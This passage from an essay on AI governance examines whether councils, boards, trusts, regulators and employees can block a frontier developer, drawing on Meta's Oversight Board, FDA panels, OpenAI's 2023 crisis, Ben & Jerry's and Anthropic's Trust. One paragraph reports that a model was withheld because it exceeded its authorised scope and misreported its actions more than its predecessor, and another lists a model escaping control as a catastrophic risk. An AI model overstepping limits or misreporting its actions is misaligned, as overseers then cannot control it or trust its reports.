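| Cost of the public objection | −6 | −6 |
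| Net result for the developer | 4 | −1 |

If the objection is only advisory, the developer ignores it and gains 4. If the objection also delays the plan by five months, the developer would lose 1 by going ahead, so it drops the plan. The developer would break even at a delay of four months. The same five-month delay without a public objection wouldn't be enough either, because the developer would still gain 5.

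A dominance-seeker may value the plan far more than an ordinary company would. If a permanent lead is worth 100 to it, it still gains 94 by ignoring the advice, or 89 by waiting five months and then going ahead. Embarrassment and delay might stop an ordinary company from taking an ordinary risk, but only a veto can stop a dominance-seeker from pursuing a prize this large.

The example leaves out several things that could change the result. Public anger fades, and if the developer's loss from the objection also falls by 1 each month, only 1 unit of it remains after five months and the developer again gains 4. If rivals face the same delay, the plan could still be worth nearly 10 when the delay ends. The developer could also use the time to lobby or to find evidence that answers the objection. Most importantly, the example ignores whether the objectors are right, so the same delay would make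 the developer drop even a cure for a disease.

The example also assumes that objectors can challenge the decisions that matter. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that companies that consult the public usually choose the questions and judge for themselves whether the answers are feasible. They may ask how a chatbot should behave but not whether to build the next model. Cohen and Suzor therefore want outside groups to be able to organise, obtain independent information and challenge decisions without being invited.

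### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced an independent Oversight Board in 2018 after years of criticism over hate speech and wrongly deleted posts. Meta must follow the Board's decisions on whether particular posts stay up. The Board's recommendations about Meta's general policies are advisory, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

Meta has kept its promise to obey the Oversight Board's binding decisions, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its first five years. But these decisions cover very little. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions for 2024. *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* notes that the Board has no say over political advertising or how Meta ranks posts in its news feed.

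The Board's record on policy advice is harder to assess. According to the five-year review, Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. The annual report's figure is 74%, but this includes recommendations still in progress and others that Meta describes as things it already does. The report's detailed breakdown, as of August 2025, is much less favorable.

| Status of recommendation | Number | Share |
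|---|---|---|
| Published information shows Meta implemented it | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows Meta implemented part of it | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done it or already does it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined it, in some cases after studying feasibility | 46 | 15% |
| Meta omitted or reframed it | 26 | 8% |

Outsiders can therefore confirm that Meta at least partly followed about a third of the advice. Even that share is hard to interpret, because a company will more readily accept advice that requires little sacrifice, and advisers who want to be heard may learn to offer that kind of advice.

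Some of the advice did make a difference. Under a programme called cross-check, Meta gave prominent users' posts extra reviews before removing them, and harmful posts could stay up for weeks or months while they waited. The Board made 32 recommendations, and Meta later reported that for 90% of the review tasks created in the first half of 2023, the time to resolve them had fallen by 96% from the previous six months. However, the Board took up the subject only after a whistleblower revealed that the programme existed.

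The Oversight Board's advice carried less weight when Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted to change direction. In January 2025 he announced the end of the company's American fact-checking programme. In April the Board called the decision hasty and recommended that Meta study the replacement more closely, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025). By then Meta had shut the programme down. An objection that delayed the closure might have given the Board time to make its case first.

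Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two of the Board's members, argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that AI companies should set up independent bodies that publish reasoned decisions, some binding and some advisory, and should respond publicly to both. Each body would judge its company by standards that the company can't change when they become inconvenient. They also relay a complaint by Suzanne Nossel, a fellow Board member, that Anthropic's constitution, which sets out principles for Claude, has no enforcement mechanism. Nossel (2026), in *Tying Tech to the Mast*, also draws on the Board's experience to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before he could hear the Sirens. A company would similarly need to accept binding dissent before it has a model it badly wants to use.

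These are insiders' views of their own institution, but their distinction between binding and advisory powers is sensible. It is less clear whether a frontier developer would comply as Meta has. Restoring a post it would rather delete does Meta little harm, but a single decision could put a frontier developer's whole lead at stake, giving it a much stronger reason to fight the body that made the decision.

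### The FDA and its advisers

The FDA's advisory committees advise on decisions that can be worth billions of dollars. Before approving a drug, the agency may ask a panel of outside experts to vote, usually in public, but it can ignore the result. Because the agency receiving the advice is a regulator, it has less reason than a developer to want a particular answer.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) covers all 376 panel meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA's final action went against the panel's recommendation in 22% of cases. The FDA was stricter than the panel in three-quarters of these disagreements and more lenient in the rest, about 5.5% of all cases. Disagreement was more common when the panel was divided. It was not associated with media coverage, which gives little support to the idea that publicity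 makes the FDA follow advice.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. They found that the FDA followed 88% of the votes they could compare with its actions. They also tracked new drugs for longer, and this changes how the 88% figure should be read.

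| Panel's vote on a new drug | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 | Median time from vote to approval, if approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) | 74 days |
| Against | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) | 700 days |

(The later count leaves out eight votes that a second vote on the same drug replaced.) A third of the drugs that panels had voted against eventually reached the market, typically after about two years. For these drugs, the negative votes look more like delaying objections than refusals. That may be a good outcome, since a manufacturer can use the time to collect better evidence. But the FDA usually didn't ask the panel to review the new evidence before approving the drug.

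High agreement doesn't prove that the panels had much influence. Daval and colleagues note that the panels may have persuaded the FDA, the experts may have predicted what it would do anyway, or the FDA may have organised the meetings to get the answer it wanted. The FDA also consulted the panels less over time, holding 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, interprets this as a sign that the agency is strategic about when it seeks advice. Daval and colleagues are more cautious and mention the cost of meetings and the pandemic as other possible reasons. Whatever the reason, an agency that decides when to consult its advisers can avoid an unwelcome vote by not consulting them.

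The FDA consulted its advisers on aducanumab, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease, then approved the drug on grounds it hadn't asked them about. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because it expected them to fail. It later reported that patients on a high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, while the other trial showed no significant benefit. In November 2020, ten of the 11 advisers voted against the drug and one abstained, according to *Conventional Versus New Treatment*. The FDA approved it in June 2021 because it reduced amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* (Heidebrink and Paulson, 2024) explains that the agency hadn't asked the advisers whether a reduction in plaques was an acceptable substitute for evidence that patients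 did better.

Ignoring the panel did have consequences, but only after the approval. Three panel members resigned, several large hospital systems refused to offer the drug, and congressional investigators called the approval process "rife with irregularities". Most importantly, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted its coverage in April 2022 to patients in clinical studies. *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that Biogen announced the drug's discontinuation in January 2024, citing its priorities and denying any concerns about safety or effectiveness.

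The panel could only advise, but Medicare controlled money that Biogen needed. An AI council's objections could carry similar force if an outside party, such as a supplier of computing power, agreed in advance not to support a plan without the council's approval. That supplier would have to be independent of the developer, and such suppliers are increasingly hard to find because cloud companies also invest in AI laboratories.

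### Who can say no to a frontier developer

At OpenAI, some objections are advisory and others are binding. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but it can only advise the chief executive. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, Stokel-Walker reports. How freely the committee uses this formal veto will depend partly on who appoints its members. It's less clear who has the final say at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board.

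In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. These concerned whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported the actions it had taken, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

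Jain's explanation gives the reasons for the decision but doesn't establish who made it. The advisory group may have recommended against release and Sam Altman, the chief executive, may have agreed. He may have decided before anyone objected, or the committee may have told him it would halt the release if he didn't. The first case would be a success for advisory dissent and the last for binding dissent, but outsiders can't tell which occurred. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit for what he calls a "seemingly unilateral" decision, but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. OpenAI evidently can act on bad test results when its leaders are willing, but we don't know what would have happened if they hadn't been. Deciding not to release a model also doesn't by itself stop the company from using it internally.

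Employees have much less formal power. In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that some staff who doubted the safety of their companies' strongest models wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded publicly that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic that it might slow down or hold back. But they were answering a journalist, and no rule obliged them to answer their own staff. Employees have informal power if enough threaten to leave together, but it doesn't always strengthen oversight. At OpenAI in 2023, they used it to help restore a chief executive whom the board had dismissed.

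*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, an August 2026 article in The Next Web, describes the powers over general-purpose models that the European Commission gained that month under the AI Act. The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can also refer a dangerous model to the Commission through a formal alert, and the Commission then decides whether to investigate.

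A company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk a fine of at most €1.5 billion, which it might pay for a decisive lead. It can't buy its way out of a market ban so easily. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission may be objecting to something that millions of people already use. A market ban is also a weak threat against a developer that wants to keep its best model for itself.

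Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. None of the proposals was law in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main features | Force of an official objection |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Can block a dangerous model |
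| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Can block a dangerous model and require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act would answer Jackson's complaint most directly, because a developer could no longer release a model on its own judgment. But approval at release comes too late if the danger lies in what the developer does with the model beforehand. The SAFE AI Act's limits on capabilities might apply at that earlier stage, and its evaluators would have a better chance of seeing what the developer does then. Most of that bill's measures would not start for 18 months, which is a long time at the current pace of development.

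### The case against binding dissent

The most common complaint about vetoes is that they cause paralysis. Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription* criticises a consultancy's advice that companies using AI should set up at least seven committees or other oversight structures. Each additional body can reject a project, and if several must approve it and each meets monthly or quarterly, even a modest project will take many months.

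Most of the paralysis comes from the number of separate vetoes, and a single council with a strong veto can avoid it. Suppose seven reviewers each have a 90% chance of recognising a good plan, and their mistakes are independent. If each has a veto, the plan has a 48% chance of passing. If they sit on one council that needs five votes to approve it, the chance is 97%. The Stanford article also accepts that deliberate friction may be right in fields such as medicine and finance. Friction seems at least as justified for the use of a model that could produce a permanent lead.

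A harder problem is hold-up, where an objector who can stop a plan demands something in return for letting it through. In the earlier example, the developer gains 4 if it ignores a public objection and 10 if nobody objects, so it would pay an adviser up to 6 to stay silent. It would pay someone with a veto up to 10 not to use it. A rival's friend on the council might ask for access to the model, and a government might ask for a version without safeguards.

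Requiring three objectors makes this kind of extortion harder, because three members have to join in. It also helps the developer get its plan approved. If any member could veto the plan, the developer would have to win over all five undecided members, but under the five-vote rule it needs only three. No threshold removes both dangers, but the council can reduce them by requiring objectors to tie their reasons to published criteria and by forbidding any concession that doesn't reduce the risk they identified.

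An override also helps, since it limits what an unreasonable objector can demand. If three members block a plan, the developer could ask a separate panel to approve it by a large majority and with published reasons. A dominance-seeker might then concentrate on capturing the panel, so nobody who stands to gain from the plan should choose the panel's members. The veto should remain in force while the panel deliberates.

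Critics also worry about blame. An official who approves a dangerous model may be publicly blamed, but few people will ever know who delayed a cure, so the official has a personal reason to refuse. From 2008 to 2015, the FDA tended to be stricter than its advisers, which fits this explanation, although it may also have had good scientific reasons. The Stanford article warns that when many committees review a decision, each assumes that another has checked it properly and none feels responsible for the result. A developer could then cite the council's approval to deflect blame when something goes wrong.

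The council should publish its reasons for refusing a plan as well as for approving one, including an estimate of what will be lost by refusing. The developer should remain liable for harm even if the council approved the plan, so that it has no reason to seek approval merely as protection. These measures make the blame officials face less one-sided, though officials will still care about it.

A veto can also protect dominance that already exists. Suppose the council approves the plan with the required five votes and later discovers that the developer lied about it. If withdrawing approval also takes five votes, the developer's two allies and one hesitant member can keep the model running.

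The force of an objection should therefore depend on what it would stop. It should take five votes to start using the model and five to continue at each review, but any three members should be able to suspend its use between reviews, even if all the others object. Two members acting in bad faith could then suspend a useful model by misleading one honest colleague. The developer would lose some weeks of work before the council could correct that mistake, but the council might never be able to correct the opposite mistake of leaving the model running.

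## Whether objectors can be removed or overruled

The power to object lasts only as long as the objectors keep their jobs. Suppose three council members suspend the developer's model on a Monday. By Friday, the minister who appoints the council has dismissed all three and their replacements have lifted the suspension, all without anyone breaking the voting rules.

An objector who is hard to dismiss still needs information about what the developer is doing, money that the developer doesn't control, and staff who can carry out a decision, for example by cutting off access to the model. The developer can safely ignore a council member who lacks these, even one appointed for life.

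### Ways to neutralise an objector

| Method | How it would work against the council | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | The minister replaces members who object | Fixed terms, with dismissal only for misconduct that an independent body has confirmed |
| Packing | The minister adds seats and fills them with allies | A number of seats that the minister can't change, and thresholds set as a share of all seats |
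| Empty seats | The minister doesn't replace members who leave | Members stay until a successor arrives, and another body appoints one after a deadline |
| Starving of information | The developer reports late or leaves out bad results | Direct access to systems and staff, and the right to hire experts |
| Starving of money or staff | The government cuts the budget after an objection | Funding for several years from a levy on all developers |
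| Changing the charter | The developer's friends rewrite the council's powers | A long delay before changes take effect, with existing objections still in force |
| Going around the objector | The developer moves the model to another company | Rules that apply to every copy of the model, whoever owns it |
| Exit | Staff and investors threaten to leave and take the work elsewhere | Outside custody of the model, suppliers bound in advance, and reasons published at once |

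Small details in the rules can make these methods much harder to use. If a decision needs five votes however many seats there are, and the developer has two allies, the minister only has to add three seats and fill them with more allies. If it needs five-sevenths of all seats, the minister has to add 11, which gives the developer 13 votes out of 18. Staggered terms also help, because if members serve for seven years and one seat comes up each year, a minister who replaces members as their terms end would need at least three years to get the developer five votes.

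Exit is the hardest method to guard against, because it doesn't require anyone to touch the objector's legal powers.

### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board seemed about as hard to remove as an objector can be. It governed a nonprofit that controlled the business, its directors chose their own successors, and investors couldn't vote them out. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They also removed Greg Brockman, the sixth director, as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples.

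Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many had money at stake, because the crisis had put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted against Altman, also signed. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of those four directors gave up their seats.

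No court had overruled the directors, and they could have held out. But they might then have controlled a company with hardly any staff while its former employees built similar models at Microsoft, where the board had no authority.

People involved have given different accounts of why the board acted. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. The law firm WilmerHale conducted the review for OpenAI's new board, which published only a summary. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's safety processes. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, think the directors acted at least partly because they believed the company's safety mission required it.

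These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because directors can't oversee safety when they can't believe what the chief executive tells them about it, even if no particular product worries them.

The board might have done better if it had told employees what Altman had concealed. An outside custodian could also have kept the models from a rival, but employees could still have taken their knowledge there. Preventing them from leaving would be difficult, since California voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, and a pact between companies not to hire each other's staff can break competition law. It might also be unwise, because the threat to leave is one of the few checks employees have on a board that acts in bad faith.

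### OpenAI since October 2025

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove all its directors. California's attorney general secured this power for the Foundation in the memorandum that also gave its safety committee authority over releases. Under another condition of the restructuring, which Delaware's attorney general also negotiated, the directors of the business may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security matters.

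The main weakness is that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, so disciplining that board would largely mean disciplining themselves. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made some exceptions, such as Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the Foundation's board. The safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

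Jesse Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that Altman had selected OpenAI's current board and that it was unlikely to do "anything crazy" soon. But he didn't think its members were any more constrained than the directors of 2023, and he wanted people to judge the arrangement by who might hold those seats in several decades. If the structure got in the way of a stock-market listing, he also wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change their agreement.

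The attorneys general therefore oversee the people who are supposed to oversee the company, but they have weaknesses of their own. Both are elected politicians who may have reasons to please a large employer, and their successors may be less interested in oversight. The restructuring also didn't remove the threat that defeated the board in 2023. The Foundation could lawfully dismiss the commercial directors, but the employees could again threaten to leave.

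### Ben & Jerry's

Unilever, a consumer-goods company, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to leave it with a board that Unilever couldn't control. Nine of the 11 directors chose one another and their successors, and only a majority of the nine could have one of them removed. The board had primary responsibility for Ben & Jerry's social mission and could block uses of the Ben & Jerry's trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

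According to Fried and Reiter, this worked without open conflict for two decades. The board later claimed that its objection had persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's board decided, against Unilever's wishes, to end sales in the territories Israel has occupied since 1967. Avi Zinger, who held the Israeli licence, sold there as well as in Israel, and Israeli law didn't let him refuse customers because of where they lived. Ben & Jerry's announced that it wouldn't renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board hadn't agreed to this. It sent its own statement to NBC because the staff who ran the company's website answered to the chief executive.

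At least six American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. Unilever settled with him in June 2022 by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names in Israel and the territories for as long as he liked. The board went to court, claiming among other things that Unilever had refused to pay the independent directors. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised to buy ingredients from a Palestinian almond collective and to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups, but Zinger kept his rights.

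The two sides were soon in court again. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying the foundation's trustees had resisted basic oversight. Unilever spun off its ice cream brands later that year, and in December Ben & Jerry's removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, when it introduced term limits.

Unilever had defeated the decision more than three years before that, while the directors' seats were still secure. It owned the rights the directors were trying to withhold, so it transferred those rights to someone else. An AI developer could do the same by moving a model to an affiliate that its board doesn't control.

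### Whether guardians defeat their own mission

Fried and Reiter use Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI to argue against what they call self-appointed mission guardians. These are people who can override investors to serve a public purpose and who choose their own successors. Other scholars mostly expect such guardians to do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its employees own shares. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen but think guardians may also do too much. A purpose such as benefiting humanity is so open-ended that no contract can reward guardians for achieving it, and nobody can dismiss them for pursuing it badly. The result may be what the paper calls "double trouble", in which guardians harm investors and also set back their own cause.

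Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end some sales, but those sales became permanent. At OpenAI, Altman stayed, most of the directors who had dismissed him left, and several prominent safety researchers later left too. Fried and Reiter therefore see value in a "kill switch" that would let a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians. Fried thinks investors might never need to use it, because guardians who want to keep their positions will stop short of provoking them.

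The evidence of harm is weaker than the paper's language suggests. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value within a short period in July 2021, but it also published disappointing results that month, and rising commodity prices were hurting its profits. OpenAI's investors faced a serious risk for a few days, but the company's value has since risen enormously. The harm to the mission is also hard to measure. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would be safer if the directors had kept quiet, and at Ben & Jerry's the directors did win some money for Palestinian causes. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.)

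*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) reads the Ben & Jerry's case differently, blaming an unchecked parent company. This reading fits the facts at least as well. The directors had a mission and secure seats, but Unilever controlled the chief executive, the money and the Israeli business.

The best argument against a kill switch is that investors have the most reason to use it when the guardians' objection matters most. Suppose investors would lose 5 units by dismissing the guardians, through legal fees, bad publicity and lost staff. If an objection costs them 2 units, they will accept it. If it costs them 50, they can dismiss the guardians and save 45. Guardians who understand this will back down whenever more than 5 units are at stake. That would prevent an expensive mistake like the one Fried and Reiter see at Ben & Jerry's, but it would also prevent a justified objection to a model that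 could give the company a permanent lead, since no objection would cost investors more.

Fried and Reiter acknowledge that a kill switch makes guardians less able to protect society, and say they don't know whether fully insulated guardians at OpenAI are good for society. Fried and Reiter are mainly warning investors, who have reason to worry about guardians doing too much even when the public would benefit.

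One compromise would let investors dismiss the guardians without cancelling their objections. The dismissal might take effect after a year, and any objection already made would stand until new guardians, chosen by someone with no financial stake, had reviewed it. Investors could then remove reckless guardians, but not in time to save a plan the guardians had objected to. To limit the damage during that year, the guardians' powers should cover only a few listed acts, such as training or transferring a model, not the company's public positions.

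### Anthropic's Trust before and after the listing

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to give people without a financial stake in the company a say over its board. The Trust has seats for five trustees, who serve renewable one-year terms. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company's board chose the first trustees, and that trustees now choose their fellow trustees after notifying a board committee. Since February 2026, the Trust has had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors.

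Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. It now has five classes of stock, which separate voting power from ownership to an unusual degree.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors |
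| A | The public, the co-founders and other shareholders | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

The Trust has no veto over models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. They have to work through the directors they choose, and they can lose their majority if a seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter in force before the listing, noted in October that one of the Trust's four board seats had been vacant since a director resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three by shareholders, and Dario Amodei,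 as chief executive, could break a tie.

The trustees have better access to information than many objectors do. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the Trust as the company's outside lawyers, describe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* a broad right to request information and resources. The company may refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions, including, according to loops, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. That notice would at least warn them if the company tried what Unilever did. If the trustees neglected their duties, the company and some large, long-standing shareholders could sue to enforce the Trust's terms.

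The original rules offered three ways to change the Trust, according to Morley and colleagues. The trustees could agree to a change with the shareholders or, until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the Trust without the trustees. This last route is the kill switch that Fried and Reiter praise. Anthropic called it a "failsafe" and said the required majority would grow as the Trust gained power. The company didn't publish the figures, so outsiders couldn't tell how hard the failsafe would be to use. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the possibility that shareholders could undo the Trust fairly easily.

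The power to overrule the Trust seems to have passed from investors to insiders with the listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Outside investors can't form a majority of the general vote without the founders, because the founders' single share carries more votes than all the Class A shares combined. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Outside investors could remove the Trust on their own only if a rule counted their votes separately from the founders'. Fried's account of how investors would restrain the trustees dates from June, before this structure became public.

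Whether this makes the Trust safer depends on the founders. Each has promised to give away 80% of their stake, so they may be less tempted than ordinary investors to remove the trustees for profit. But by Lichtenberg's figures, each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November, so each would still keep more than $4 billion.

A more serious problem is that the founders include the chief executive and the president, whom the Trust's directors are supposed to oversee. If Mowshowitz is right, these two can help remove their supervisor. They would need the employees' support, which is a real check, but in 2023 OpenAI's employees sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive.

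The founders' share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it, while the Trust's share never expires. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The Trust might then become the kind of entrenched guardian that Fried and Reiter warn about, depending on who can still overrule it. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like a good-governance body than an AI safety body. Its four current members are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who advises the government on national security.

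### What three companies can show

Fried and Reiter found only three companies that raised money from investors while giving guardians a mission sharply at odds with profit. Their count excludes companies controlled by mission-driven bodies but without outside investors, such as Bosch and Patagonia, and companies whose controlling bodies have goals close to those of investors, such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk. These exclusions are reasonable, but they make the sample very small.

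Both companies whose investors had no kill switch, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, had a public crisis. If only a quarter of such arrangements failed, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that both did, so these two cases are evidence of a high failure rate but don't establish one. Ben & Jerry's also went 21 years without an open breakdown, whereas Anthropic's Trust had held its right to a board majority for only nine months when the company went public. Nobody has used Anthropic's failsafe, so its record can't show whether a kill switch improves guardians' behaviour.

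Three cases show that a board with full legal authority can lose to its own employees within a week, and that an owner can defeat directors it can't dismiss by giving away the asset they are trying to control. A designer should plan for both, however often they happen.

### The inspectors general

Public officials can be just as exposed to removal. American inspectors general audit federal agencies and investigate fraud and abuse inside them. A president may dismiss one, but the law requires 30 days' notice to Congress, which since 2022 must include detailed, case-specific reasons. On 24 January 2025, four days after Donald Trump returned to office, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email with immediate effect, citing "changing priorities".

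Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law, but she didn't reinstate the inspectors general. She reasoned that the president could send Congress the required notice and lawfully dismiss them again 30 days later.

The notice requirement would have given Congress 30 days to ask questions and apply political pressure, but no power to keep anyone in office. The ruling also came eight months after the dismissals, and by then any investigation the government disliked could have stalled.

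The law should void any dismissal from the AI council unless an independent body has first confirmed the misconduct. Until then, the member should keep their vote, pay and access to the developer's systems. A court should be able to restore that access within days, because a ruling eight months later would probably come too late to affect a decision with a 40-day window. American constitutional law may not allow such strong protection for every official, since presidents have broad powers to remove people who exercise executive authority. In that case, Congress might do better to give some of the work to a body outside the executive branch.

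### Employees who report concerns

Employees are the easiest objectors to remove. OpenAI used to require departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign, although he believed refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. After the journalist Kelsey Piper reported on the agreements in Vox that May, OpenAI dropped the requirement and said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares.

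California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing some employees for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues needs to show only that their report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can order temporary relief before the case is over, which makes this law more useful to an objector than the one that failed to protect the inspectors general.

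SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must send monthly updates to whoever made the report, and must inform its officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses, at least every quarter. This gets information to the board without going through the chief executive, which might have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023.

The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 have large gaps. They cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices the same danger has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. SB 53's protections don't cover contractors either. The law also limits "catastrophic risk" to, roughly, risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion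 in damage through a listed kind of event, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a model escaping its developer's control.

A company that used a model to gain lasting power over everyone else might do none of these things. The law that creates the council should therefore protect anyone who works for a developer, including contractors, when they report a breach of the council's rules. An engineer who finds that the company connected its model to the research systems before the vote could then tell the council that day, without having to show that anyone was in physical danger.

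## What outsiders must be able to check

Suppose the engineer does go to the council, and the developer denies that anyone connected the model to its research systems before the vote. The council then has one employee's word against the company's. To find out who is right, the council needs evidence that the developer couldn't choose or edit.

### Five requirements

Auditability, the council's means of getting such evidence, has five requirements.

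| Requirement | What it would mean for the council | What a developer in bad faith does without it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete records | The developer logs every training run and every internal use of the model | Leaves out the forbidden run |
| Records that nobody can alter unnoticed | An outsider can tell if an entry has changed | Rewrites the entry after hearing about the engineer |
| Access for the auditor | The auditor reads original records, visits data centres and questions staff alone | Supplies a reassuring summary |
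| An auditor the developer neither chooses nor pays | The council assigns the auditor and pays from a levy on all developers | Hires someone lenient |
| A consequence | The council suspends the model if the auditor confirms a breach | Thanks the auditor and carries on |

A developer acting in bad faith will look for whichever requirement is missing, so meeting four of the five may give very little protection.

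Transparency means publishing information, which is different from letting outsiders verify what happened. A company could publish 200 pages of true statements about its models and leave out the one run that mattered. Conversely, an auditor could establish what happened from files that the public never sees.

An evaluation can show that a model is able to write a computer virus, but not whether the company used the model for research on day 12 without permission. The council needs tests to check whether models are dangerous and audits to check whether companies follow its rules, because neither result implies the other.

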